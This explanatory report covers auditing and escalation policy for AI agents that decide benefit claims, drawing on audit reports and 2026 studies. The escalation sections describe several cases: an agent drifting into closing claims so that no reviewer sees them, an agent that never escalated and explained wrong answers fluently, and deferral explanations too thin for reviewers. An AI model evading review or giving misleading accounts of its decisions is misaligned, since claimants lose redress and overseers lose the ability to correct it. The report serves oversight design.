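The second row matters to any agency that finds no errors. Sweden's Transport Agency stopped sampling its fully automated decisions on learner's permits in 2018 because it had never found a mistake that way, according to *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), a report by the national audit office, Riksrevisionen. The software grants permits but leaves refusals to staff. In 2019 it decided about 198,000 applications by itself. If the agency had checked 300 of them and found no errors, the true error rate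 could still have been almost 1%, or nearly 2,000 wrongly granted permits a year.

The agency had a reason to focus on staff, since their work had usually caused the wrong decisions it investigated. But it now relies on customer service or others to suspect a mistake in an automated decision, and someone who wrongly received a permit is unlikely to report it.

Halving the margin in the third row to half a percentage point takes four times as many cases, about 6,350. The size of the programme hardly matters. An agency with seven million grants needs roughly the same sample as one with 69,500, so a fixed percentage is a poor target. A 2% sample of seven million grants is far larger than the agency needs to estimate an overall rate, while a 2% sample of 500 grants is only ten cases.

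Spreading the audit over the year helps an agency find new defects. If a defect affects 2% of grants, an agency that audits about 31 cases a week has a 95% chance of drawing at least one example within five weeks. The auditors must still recognise it among the one or two unrelated errors they find in a typical week.

### Small groups and weighted samples

Auditors can miss a small defect even with a fairly large sample. Suppose the agent misreads payslips from one payroll company. Only 695 of the 69,500 grants rely on those payslips, and a fifth of these are wrong. Those 139 errors make up 0.2% of all grants. A simple random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none of them. A sample of 1,590 would contain about three, but also nearly 70 errors with other causes, so the auditors might not notice that the three are connected. If the agency drew cases only from grants that relied on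 this company's payslips, a sample of 14 would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing an error.

Stratified sampling makes this possible. The agency divides its decisions into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. It can then audit a larger share of the rare or costly cases, provided it corrects for this when it calculates the overall rate. Each audited case counts for the number of cases it represents, which is 1 divided by its chance of selection:

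estimated errors = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over all the errors found

In the next example, the agency suspects that the agent struggles with self-employed claimants and audits 500 of their grants, along with 500 others.

| | Self-employed | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 4,500 | 65,000 |
| Grants audited | 500 | 500 |
| Errors found | 100 | 16 |
| Grants that each audited case represents | 9 | 130 |
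| Estimated errors | 900 | 2,080 |

Pooling the audits without weights gives 116 errors in 1,000 cases, or 11.6%. With weights, the total is 2,980 errors in 69,500 grants, or 4.3%, which is almost exactly the true rate.

Oversampling makes the overall estimate slightly less precise, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a simple random sample of 1,000. But the simple sample would include only about 65 self-employed claimants, so the margin for their error rate would be nearly 10 points, compared with less than 4 when 500 are sampled. For very large payments, the agency might audit every case, and each would then count once.

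Useful strata are based on possible sources of error, such as a data source, a type of document, a recently changed rule or a new version of the agent. An agency can oversample only the groups it has thought of, so it also needs to draw some cases from everything else. Checking only flagged cases would bring back the selective labels problem.

### Germany's random checks of tax returns

German law requires random checks when tax offices use automated systems to decide which returns need a closer look. Under section 88(5) of the tax code, officials must fully examine a sufficient number of randomly chosen cases, as well as those the system picks out. They must also be able to select cases themselves, and the authorities must regularly evaluate whether the system works. The code does not define "sufficient", and it prohibits publishing the details of these systems if that could undermine consistent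 and lawful taxation.

The random cases are important because the software looks for returns that might cost the state revenue. If it finds no such risk, it can issue the assessment without any official reading the return. The error may therefore go unnoticed when a taxpayer forgets a deduction and pays too much, while a random check could find overpayments as well as underpayments.

How well this works depends on how thoroughly officials check the selected cases. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by one state's audit court, examined 488 randomly selected assessments and found deficiencies in 293 (60%). Officials had checked these cases no more thoroughly than ordinary ones, in which they look only at the points the software flags. They had sought further facts in only one case in five, and had skipped simple checks, such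 as the distance from home to work, even when the taxpayer's figure looked doubtful. The errors cost the state about €175,000 net.

The state had also cut its random quota from 3% to 2%, in line with the rest of Germany, but this mattered much less. With more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, 2% is about 26,000 cases. If 10% of assessments were wrong, the cut would widen the margin of error from about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Shallow checks do far more damage because they miss errors however many cases officials open. The national working groups that adjust the software rely mostly on these random cases, so they may conclude that the software misses few errors.

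The state tax office replied that officials had handled most of the cases before it introduced new training, and that they had since been correcting more returns. But the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz wanted precise instructions for officials to ask for receipts and not accept a figure merely because it seemed plausible. It also criticised the tax office for relying mainly on the average extra tax that the checks brought in. To improve the software, the developers need to know why officials changed an assessment, which an average does not show.

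Auditors in Bavaria and Berlin reported similar weaknesses. Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Jahresbericht 2022* (2022) added that Bavaria had never evaluated its model for sorting taxpayers into risk classes, although the law required it to. The audit court suggested special quality teams for the random cases. According to Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), the finance ministry declined because there was no evidence across the states that such teams helped. Only North Rhine-Westphalia had them, so there was little evidence available. The ministry later covered the subject at a conference and in training courses, and the court accepted that this largely met its concerns. Another check of the files would be needed to establish whether the audits have become more thorough.

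### Checking automatic approvals in Canada

Canada's immigration department automatically approves eligibility for some visitor visa applications and sends a share of them to officers for a full review. This check is nearly blind because the officers do not see the system's analysis and can decide eligibility much as they would in any other case.

To estimate an error rate from these reviews, the department would have to select files at random and compare each officer's decision with the software's. If it chose files because they looked unusual, the reviews could still catch mistakes, but the resulting error rate would not apply to the other approvals. The officer's later decision on admissibility cannot replace this comparison because it concerns a different question.

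### What Sweden's auditors found

Thirteen Swedish agencies made 121 million fully automated decisions in 2019, according to *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), the English summary of the Swedish National Audit Office audit that covered learner's permits. The systems followed fixed rules, and none used AI to make the decision. All but one agency had found wrong decisions. Nearly as many agencies had learned of these errors from the public as from their own checks.

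The auditors examined three agencies closely and concluded that all of them did far too little to check whether automated decisions were right. The social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, had already found errors in 10% of the 1,000 random cases it checked in 2016 of parental benefit, which pays parents to stay home with a child. Given the sample size, the true rate was probably between 8% and 12%. The errors affected only 2% of the days the agency had paid for. It had long known that some parents claimed for days when they were working, which the software could not detect.

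Försäkringskassan began checking another 10,000 random cases in September 2019 and planned to finish by April 2020, but had not finished by October. Meanwhile, it removed automated decisions from its regular payment checks so that these could focus on staff mistakes. It planned targeted checks of the automated decisions instead, but by October it had not introduced them for parental benefit. More than half of its 3.3 million parental benefit decisions in 2019 had been fully automated. Riksrevisionen points out that the agency's own quality analysis rated the automated process as good, although the analysis was based on a yearly follow-up that covered only manual work.

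The Swedish Tax Agency used a random sample to estimate how much tax it was missing, but it left out returns that people had approved without changes, all of which are decided automatically by software. Because these returns had no chance of being selected, weighting the sample could not make up for their absence. The agency relied on tests of its IT systems to ensure that automated decisions were correct. Such tests can show that the software applies its rules properly, but not whether an employer reported the right salary.

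### What an audit can get wrong

Auditors make mistakes too, and the agency can correct for them if it knows how often they do. Let c be the share of wrong grants that auditors recognise and e the share of correct grants that they wrongly fault. Then

error rate found = r·c + (1 − r)·e

and so

true error rate = (error rate found − e) ÷ (c − e)

If auditors recognise 80% of errors (c) and fault 2% of correct grants (e), they will report an error rate of 5.4% when the true rate is 4.3%. The distortion is much greater for a very accurate agent, whose true rate of 0.5% would be reported as 2.4%. Shallow checks like those in Germany can instead understate the rate. If auditors recognise only 30% of errors and never fault a correct grant, they will report a true rate of 4.3% as 1.3%. The agency can estimate c and e with test files, as it can for reviewers.

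Some facts emerge only after an audit. An employer may correct its pay records, or the agency may learn that a claimant's partner had moved in months before the claim. Re-examining part of each sample a year later would show how many errors the first audit could not have found.

When its agent makes a decision, an agency should save the evidence the agent used, because reviewers may not be able to assess the decision without it. Lawyers at Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, once reviewed automated decisions on the benefit for parents of sick children. The system had collected a lot of data before deciding, but the case files contained so little of it that the lawyers could not always tell whether the agency had investigated enough.

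The audit should also report unresolved cases separately instead of counting them as correct. Suppose auditors examine 300 grants, find 13 errors and cannot resolve another 30 cases. The error rate in the sample is then between 4.3% and 14.3%, before allowing for sampling error. Leaving out the 30 unresolved cases would give 4.8%, which is right only if they have the same error rate as the rest.

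### Using AI to choose what people check

A full audit takes a lot of staff time, and people may not need to examine every part of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose which parts a person should judge. In its method, an AI system first assesses every factor that matters to a decision. A person then assesses only a few of them, and a statistical model combines both sets of assessments to predict the final outcome.

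The value of asking a person about a factor depends on how much the factor affects the decision and how uncertain it remains after the AI's assessment. In the simplest case, where the factors' remaining uncertainties are independent, the value is the factor's squared weight times its remaining variance. For a benefit claim, a person might check earnings, which often decide the case and are easy to misread, but not a date of birth that matches an official register.

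The researchers tested the method on about 3,400 papers submitted to an AI conference, using ten aspects such as novelty and clarity. It predicted the final review scores about as well as full human review, with 20–30% of the human input. Simple selection rules worked well. The method is promising for routine review, but it treats the human assessments as correct. It also needs past cases with human assessments to learn which factors matter. A benefits agency could get those cases from a random audit.

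An agency might also want an AI system to do the auditing. Tan and colleagues cite several studies in which language models reviewing papers were too generous and missed subtle technical flaws. An auditor built on the same model as the agent may also misread a payslip the way the agent did and confirm the mistake. Using a different model helps, but two models may still share a faulty data source or a wrong interpretation of the law.

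The agency can still use the AI auditor to sort grants into strata for human auditors to sample. Suppose the AI checks all 69,500 grants and flags 2,000 as doubtful. People then audit random samples of 400 flagged grants and 900 of the others.

| | Flagged by the AI | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 2,000 | 67,500 |
| Audited by people | 400 | 900 |
| Errors found | 240 | 24 |
| Grants that each audited case represents | 5 | 75 |
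| Estimated errors | 1,200 | 1,800 |

The AI auditor missed about 60% of the 3,000 wrongful grants, but the estimated total is still right because people also checked grants the auditor had passed. The 24 errors they found among those grants deserve the closest investigation, since both the agent and the auditor had accepted the claims.

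## Writing an escalation policy for an AI agent

An escalation policy has to cover every outcome the AI agent can produce. A rule that a person reviews every refusal misses cases where the agent turns someone down without issuing one. For example, the agent can ask for a document and close the claim when none arrives, pay only part of what the claimant asked for, or leave the claim pending.

### Listing the outcomes

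| What the agent does | Why an error can escape review | What the policy should require |
|---|---|---|
| Grants everything | Nobody complains about an overpayment | Random audit, plus prior review of large sums that are hard to recover |
| Grants part, or sets a lower amount or later start date | The system records a grant | A person reviews whatever the agent withheld |
| Refuses, cuts or stops a benefit, or imposes a debt or penalty | The rule may name only new refusals | A person reviews it before it takes effect |
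| Asks for more evidence | It looks like a neutral step | A stated reason, and spot checks on whether the agency already had the evidence |
| Closes or dismisses the claim | The system records missing paperwork | The same review as a refusal |
| Suspends payment or leaves the claim pending | There is no decision to review | A person takes over after a fixed number of days |
| Hands the case to staff | A vague note gives staff nothing to act on | A note naming the missing fact and what would settle the case |

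Most of these gaps have already harmed people. VA's burial claims system paid two allowances without acting on the transport bill, Michigan froze hundreds of thousands of pandemic claims without deciding them, and SNAP offices can record a denial as proper when the applicant could not get through for an interview.

Partial grants need their own row because agents are worse at setting amounts than at making yes-or-no decisions. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six language models on 3,780 synthetic insurance claims. The models decided correctly whether to pay in 74–80% of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in 48–73%. The study's measure of payment error does not distinguish overpayments from underpayments.

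An agent can come to avoid review without anyone intending it. Suppose the agency in the 100,000-claim example reviews every denial and asks its developers to reduce escalations. After an update, the agent requests another document in 5,000 cases it would previously have refused. If 2,000 claimants do not reply and the agent closes their claims, the agency records 2,000 fewer refusals. At the earlier error rate for denials, about 230 of those people had valid claims, and no reviewer sees their files.

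The remedy is to count every outcome as adverse by default, unless the agent pays the claim in full by the deadline or a written exception applies. The rule then covers new features automatically.

Ordinary software outside the agent should enforce the default, because an agent that interprets its own instructions can follow them in form only. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on synthetic banking cases and found that 27% of the cases the model deferred came with an explanation too thin to help a reviewer. The share fell to 7% when fixed rules outside the model handled the clear-cut cases. The model's own explanations did not improve, since about 41% of those it still wrote were too thin. The 27% figure is rough because it comes from a small number of deferrals.

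The agency should also check that its review step can actually stop a decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of how to run AI programming agents, distinguishes gates that control whether an action runs from advisory reviews, which can record a rejection while the action goes ahead. For a claims agent, the letter and payment systems should reject any adverse decision that lacks a reviewer's approval. The agency can test this by submitting a dummy refusal, having a reviewer reject it, and confirming that no letter goes out.

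### Setting review by direction, cost and reversibility

At a minimum, the policy uses the direction of a decision to determine review, and requires a person to review adverse decisions. The harm an error would cause and how easily the decision could be reversed then determine which grants also need review, and which adverse decisions need more than one person's approval.

Reversibility is how much of the harm a later correction can undo. Suppose an agency wrongly grants one claimant $1,000 a month and another a lump sum of $12,000. If it usually discovers such errors after two months, it loses $2,000 on the first and perhaps all $12,000 on the second. With 4.3% of grants wrong, the expected loss per grant is about $86 for the monthly benefit and $518 for the lump sum. The case for reviewing the lump sum before payment is much stronger, even though the agent is equally accurate on both. Social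 Security's checks on disability grants have a similar justification.

When an agency reclaims an overpayment, it gets its money back but leaves the claimant in debt, as happened to many carers in the UK. The policy should therefore require the agency to write off overpayments that its AI agent caused, unless the claimant misled it.

Back pay may come too late to undo the damage of an adverse decision, so when the agent proposes to stop an existing benefit, payments should normally continue until a person has decided. An employee who has investigated the case should make any fraud finding, because approving the agent's draft is too weak a safeguard for a penalty that can affect someone for years.

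The threshold should also reflect how good the reviewers are. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a rule for an AI agent that can pass work to a more senior model, and the arithmetic is the same for a human reviewer. At the point of decision, the agent should escalate when

agent's chance of being right < reviewer's chance of being right − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error)

When an error costs $1,000 and an escalation costs $50, the agent should escalate to a perfect reviewer whenever it is less than 95% confident in its answer. If the reviewer is right only 90% of the time, that threshold drops to 85%. Improving the reviews is better than sending more cases to weak reviewers.

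### Whether agents escalate when they should

Studies from 2026 suggest that an agency shouldn't count on AI agents to reliably recognise the cases they should not decide, which makes all of this more important.

In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026), a language-model agent investigated 60 simulated payments, half of them fraudulent, that were hard for a conventional classifier to judge. The agent could look up the transaction, the classifier's score, the accounts involved and similar past cases, then answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate". It never escalated, and it was right in 65% of cases, compared with 71.7% for the classifier alone.

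Two of the 60 cases counted as escalated, but only under a rule that Sharma wrote after seeing the results. The rule sent a case to a person when the agent contradicted a fairly confident classifier. Both cases were agent errors, and the rule missed the other 19. The agent changed the classifier's answer eight times, always to "not fraud", and was wrong six times. An agency that reviewed only accusations of fraud would have reviewed none of those eight cases. The sample is small, the payments are synthetic and the cases were unusually difficult, so the study cannot be used to estimate an error rate for real claims. Still, the agent explained its mistakes fluently, which shows that a coherent explanation is poor evidence of a correct decision.

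The study closest to a benefits agency's work is *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), by Stanford researchers working with Colorado's unemployment agency. They wrote 250 questions based on the state's law and training materials. In 56% of them, they left out facts an adjudicator would need, so the right answer was to find out more. Four AI products gave that answer in 15% of those cases on average, and the best did so in 30%.

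The basic instructions partly explain this result, because they called for a "clear determination" and did not mention the option of waiting. When the researchers told the products to defer if critical facts were missing, GPT 5.2 improved from 30% to 90% on incomplete cases. But it also deferred more often on complete cases, where its accuracy fell from 85% to 68%. In a live system, those extra deferrals would cause needless requests and longer waits.

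The researchers' method, SPEC, largely avoided this trade-off. One step lists what the law requires, another marks each requirement as satisfied or unaddressed, and a supervising step checks the result. The system decides only if no critical gap remains. It was right in 89% of both complete and incomplete cases. Without the supervising step, accuracy on incomplete cases dropped to 70%. These results come from tidy scenarios with facts removed, whereas real files also contain conflicting accounts. Even so, an agency could adopt the checklist now, because it gives the reviewer a specific gap to investigate.

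Models also escalate at different levels of uncertainty. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models tasks such as predicting loan approvals and told them how accurate a simple prediction would be. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. Switching models could therefore change an agency's escalation rate even if the policy stays the same, so the agency should repeat its tests before every switch.

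Instructions can help too. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as an escalation and let it reason for longer, the share of correct escalation decisions rose from 65% to 87%. Training a small model to calculate the expected cost worked almost perfectly, but only when the researchers supplied the accuracy figure. Without it, the model made up estimates and was right about 84% of the time. A claims agency would have to get the accuracy figure from its own audits. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which hides necessary information from programming and database agents, also found that training improved their judgement about when to ask for help.

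### Whether models lean towards granting or refusing

In the Colorado study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases (68%), although none of those cases contained a disqualifying fact. Reviewing the refusals of an agent like that would catch most of its premature decisions.

*Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (Seo, Kim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean study, found the opposite when it tested six models on whether national insurance would cover a cancer drug. In 74 of the 222 cases, the file lacked information that the rules required. The models called 28–50% of these cases eligible and at most 5% ineligible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 47% eligible and none ineligible. A policy of reviewing only refusals would have missed nearly all of these mistakes.

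The two Claude models are successive versions from the same company, so a model's brand does not determine which way an agent leans. The instructions may account for much of the difference. The Korean prompt said that a case with missing information could not be ineligible if it violated no criterion, which left "eligible" as the most likely wrong answer. The Colorado prompt had no such warning. The law and the models also differed, and neither study isolated the cause.

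Disability assessment offers only weak evidence either way. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) found that human experts granted certification slightly more often than language models did, but a higher grant rate does not establish who was right.

An agency has to measure whether its own agent, with its own instructions, leans toward granting or denying claims, because there is no general lean it can write into its policy. The test claims should include entitled people, ineligible people and files with one fact missing. If the agent grants claims when facts are missing, the agency should review more grants, at least until it fixes the problem.

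### Spending 10,000 reviews

Suppose the agency in the 100,000-claim example can carry out 10,000 reviews. It chooses cases at random within each direction, and reviewers are as accurate as before. The table shows errors corrected minus errors introduced.

| How the agency uses 10,000 reviews | Net corrections |
|---|---|
| All on denials | 741 |
| All on grants | 154 |
| 8,410 on denials and 1,590 on a random audit of grants | 648 |

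Keeping 1,590 reviews for the audit means that reviewers correct 93 fewer errors, but the audit can help explain why the agent makes mistakes. If one defect causes half of the 3,000 wrongful grants, about 34 of the audited cases will contain it. Once auditors recognise the pattern and developers repair the defect, the agency avoids 1,500 errors in the next batch of the same size. On average, the audit therefore prevents more errors than it leaves uncorrected if it has more than about a 6% chance of leading to such a repair.

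A full audit probably takes longer than an ordinary review. If each one takes three times as long, the agency has time for only 5,230 reviews of denials, and net corrections fall by 329, to 412. The audit then needs a 22% chance of success to make up for the lost corrections. An agency that doubts its chances are that high could start with a smaller audit, which would still reveal a defect this common.

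At the assumed rates, auditors would mark about 85 of the 1,590 grants as wrong, but around 30 of those 85 would be correct. A second auditor should therefore confirm an error before the agency stops anyone's payments.

The agency also couldn't keep a promise to review every refusal on this budget. It has staff time to review 10,000 of the agent's 30,500 denials, so the other 20,500 people would have to wait for a reviewer or receive an unreviewed refusal. Shorter reviews might help. In the queue model described earlier, cutting a half-hour review to ten minutes lowers the catch rate from 80% to about 42%, but the same staff time would cover 30,000 denials and produce about 900 net corrections. This gain disappears if rushed reviewers wrongly reverse more than about 2.6% of correct denials, compared with 2% at the slower pace. An agency can try both review lengths on test files before choosing.

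### Silence, disagreement and reversals

The policy should bar the agent from taking adverse action just because someone did not reply. MiDAS and Robodebt both raised debts against people who had not replied. By contrast, Afane and colleagues designed SPEC to treat an unstated fact as unknown, without assuming that it favours either side.

An agency cannot keep every unanswered claim open forever. Before closing one, it should try to reach the claimant another way and check the records it already holds. An employee can then close a new claim that lacks essential evidence, provided the claimant can reopen it without losing the original application date. The agency needs positive evidence to establish a debt, impose a penalty or make a finding of fraud, however many letters go unanswered.

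Agreeing with the agent should take reviewers as much effort as disagreeing. Both should require one short reason and the same number of steps, unlike in the Home Office's IPIC tool, and a supervisor should have to approve both or neither. Reviewers should see the evidence before the agent's reasoning, because a fluent explanation can mislead them. In a sample of cases, they should record their own decision before seeing the agent's.

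When a reviewer, auditor or tribunal overturns a decision, the agency should find the cause and search for every other case with the same cause, including grants, closed claims and decisions that were never appealed. Under Robodebt, the Australian government corrected only the debts of people who won at the tribunal. The policy should set a deadline for the search and require the agency to contact the people affected, so they do not have to discover the error themselves.

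### When to stop the agent

An agency should decide before launch how many errors would make it stop automatic grants, when it has less to lose by being strict. Suppose it accepted the agent with 4.3% of grants wrong and spreads the 1,590 audits over a year, about 130 a month. It would expect five or six errors a month. If it stops automatic grants after any month in which auditors confirm 11 or more errors, chance alone would trigger a stop about one month in 40. If the true error rate doubled, the chance of a stop would be slightly more than half in the first month and about four in five within two months.

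A count like this reacts slowly to a rare defect, so the policy needs another trigger. As soon as staff confirm a systematic error, the agent should stop deciding the kind of claim it affects, even if the agent's overall error rate looks acceptable. For example, an agent that misreads fortnightly pay could still decide claims from people who are paid monthly. A cluster of reversals for the same reason among reviewed claims should have the same effect.

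The stop should happen automatically. Otherwise, managers can keep a faulty system running by disputing the evidence, as Sweden's social insurance agency did. A named official should decide whether to restart the system. That official should not be responsible for the programme's savings target or the supplier's contract, and should publish the reason for restarting and the test results that support it.

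The policy also has to say what happens to claims in the meantime. An agency might approve everything, as one company in Medicare's WISeR pilot planned to do at first, or let claims pile up. A better fallback is to keep enough trained staff to handle the most urgent claims and to make provisional payments when the wait gets too long.

### What the law requires in late 2026

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An agency can make such decisions if legislation authorises them and includes suitable safeguards. If a decision is instead based on a contract or the person's explicit consent, the GDPR itself gives the person the right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score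 can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An agency therefore cannot assume that a nominal human sign-off exempts its agent from Article 22.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. The people overseeing such a system must be able to override and stop it, and must be aware of automation bias. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. The GDPR applies regardless of when they start.

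The UK loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if they tell the person affected, let her respond and contest the decision, and have a human intervene when she asks. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records used in disability benefit claims. A separate 1998 law allows computers to make social security decisions on the government's behalf.

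The US has no general law requiring human review of automated decisions. The Constitution's due process guarantee applies to benefits, and under *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) an agency must offer a hearing before it ends welfare payments that people depend on to live. The White House budget office's 2025 memorandum gave federal agencies a year to set up human oversight and appeals for high-impact AI, but it does not bind states running their own programmes. Afane and colleagues note that state unemployment agencies must also follow staffing rules meant to preserve human judgement.

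Some US rules for particular programmes are stricter. In Michigan, only staff may make unemployment fraud findings. Medicare Advantage insurers must have a suitable health professional review any "partially or fully adverse" decision on medical necessity before issuing it. This wording covers partial grants, which many policies overlook.

Most of the general duties give people a right to human review after a decision, but such reviews seldom expose a wrongful grant. None of the duties requires a random audit of grants, so an agency could comply with the law in all three places and still not know how often its agent pays the wrong people.

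### Choosing between three approaches

Reviewing every refusal is a simple rule. It does not rely on the agent's confidence or on anyone's estimate of how much harm hunger does, and an outsider can check whether the agency follows it. It suits programmes where most applicants are entitled and a refusal can be devastating. But it requires enough staff to review the refusals, and it does not protect against an agent that grants applications when information is missing. Where few applicants are entitled, it can increase the total number of errors.

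Choosing cases for review by the expected cost of both wrongful approvals and wrongful denials uses scarce staff more effectively. It can send a doubtful lump-sum grant to a person ahead of a refusal that is almost certainly right. Martin and colleagues support a related principle, that scrutiny should increase with a system's autonomy. They warn that blanket procedures can backfire. For example, if claimants could opt out of AI even for checking whether a form is blank, an agency would have to run two systems, which could slow everyone's claim. But the expected-cost approach depends on numbers an agency often lacks. Officials under pressure to save money could also set a low cost for wrongful denials and present the result as neutral arithmetic.

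The most cautious approach is to keep agents out of final decisions. Seo and colleagues conclude that current models should support reviewers under supervision and not decide coverage independently. *Street-Level AI* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from its finding that language models could not reproduce caseworkers' decisions about who should get help with homelessness. This approach keeps responsibility with an identifiable official, and it makes sense wherever an agency has not tested its agent. However, it causes delays because staff must decide every claim, and staff make mistakes too.

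AI assistance may not shorten those delays much. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which eight Colorado adjudicators wrote follow-up questions for past claims, with and without drafts from an AI tool. All eight found the tool useful, but it saved only four seconds on average, which could easily be chance, and did not clearly improve quality. Adjudicators sought more information in 87% of claims either way. All the claims came from people who had quit their jobs, and the trial covered only one task, so other kinds of assistance might save more time.

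An agency can combine approaches, starting by keeping the agent out of final decisions and comparing its proposals with those of staff. It can then let the agent make one kind of decision at a time, as Jarmak recommends for programming agents, beginning with simple grants that the agency can easily stop. People would still review every adverse decision, and expected cost would determine which grants they also review. This is more demanding than a refusals-only rule because the agency must measure errors in both grants and adverse decisions. If it can't measure both, it has no sound basis for letting the agent decide claims alone.
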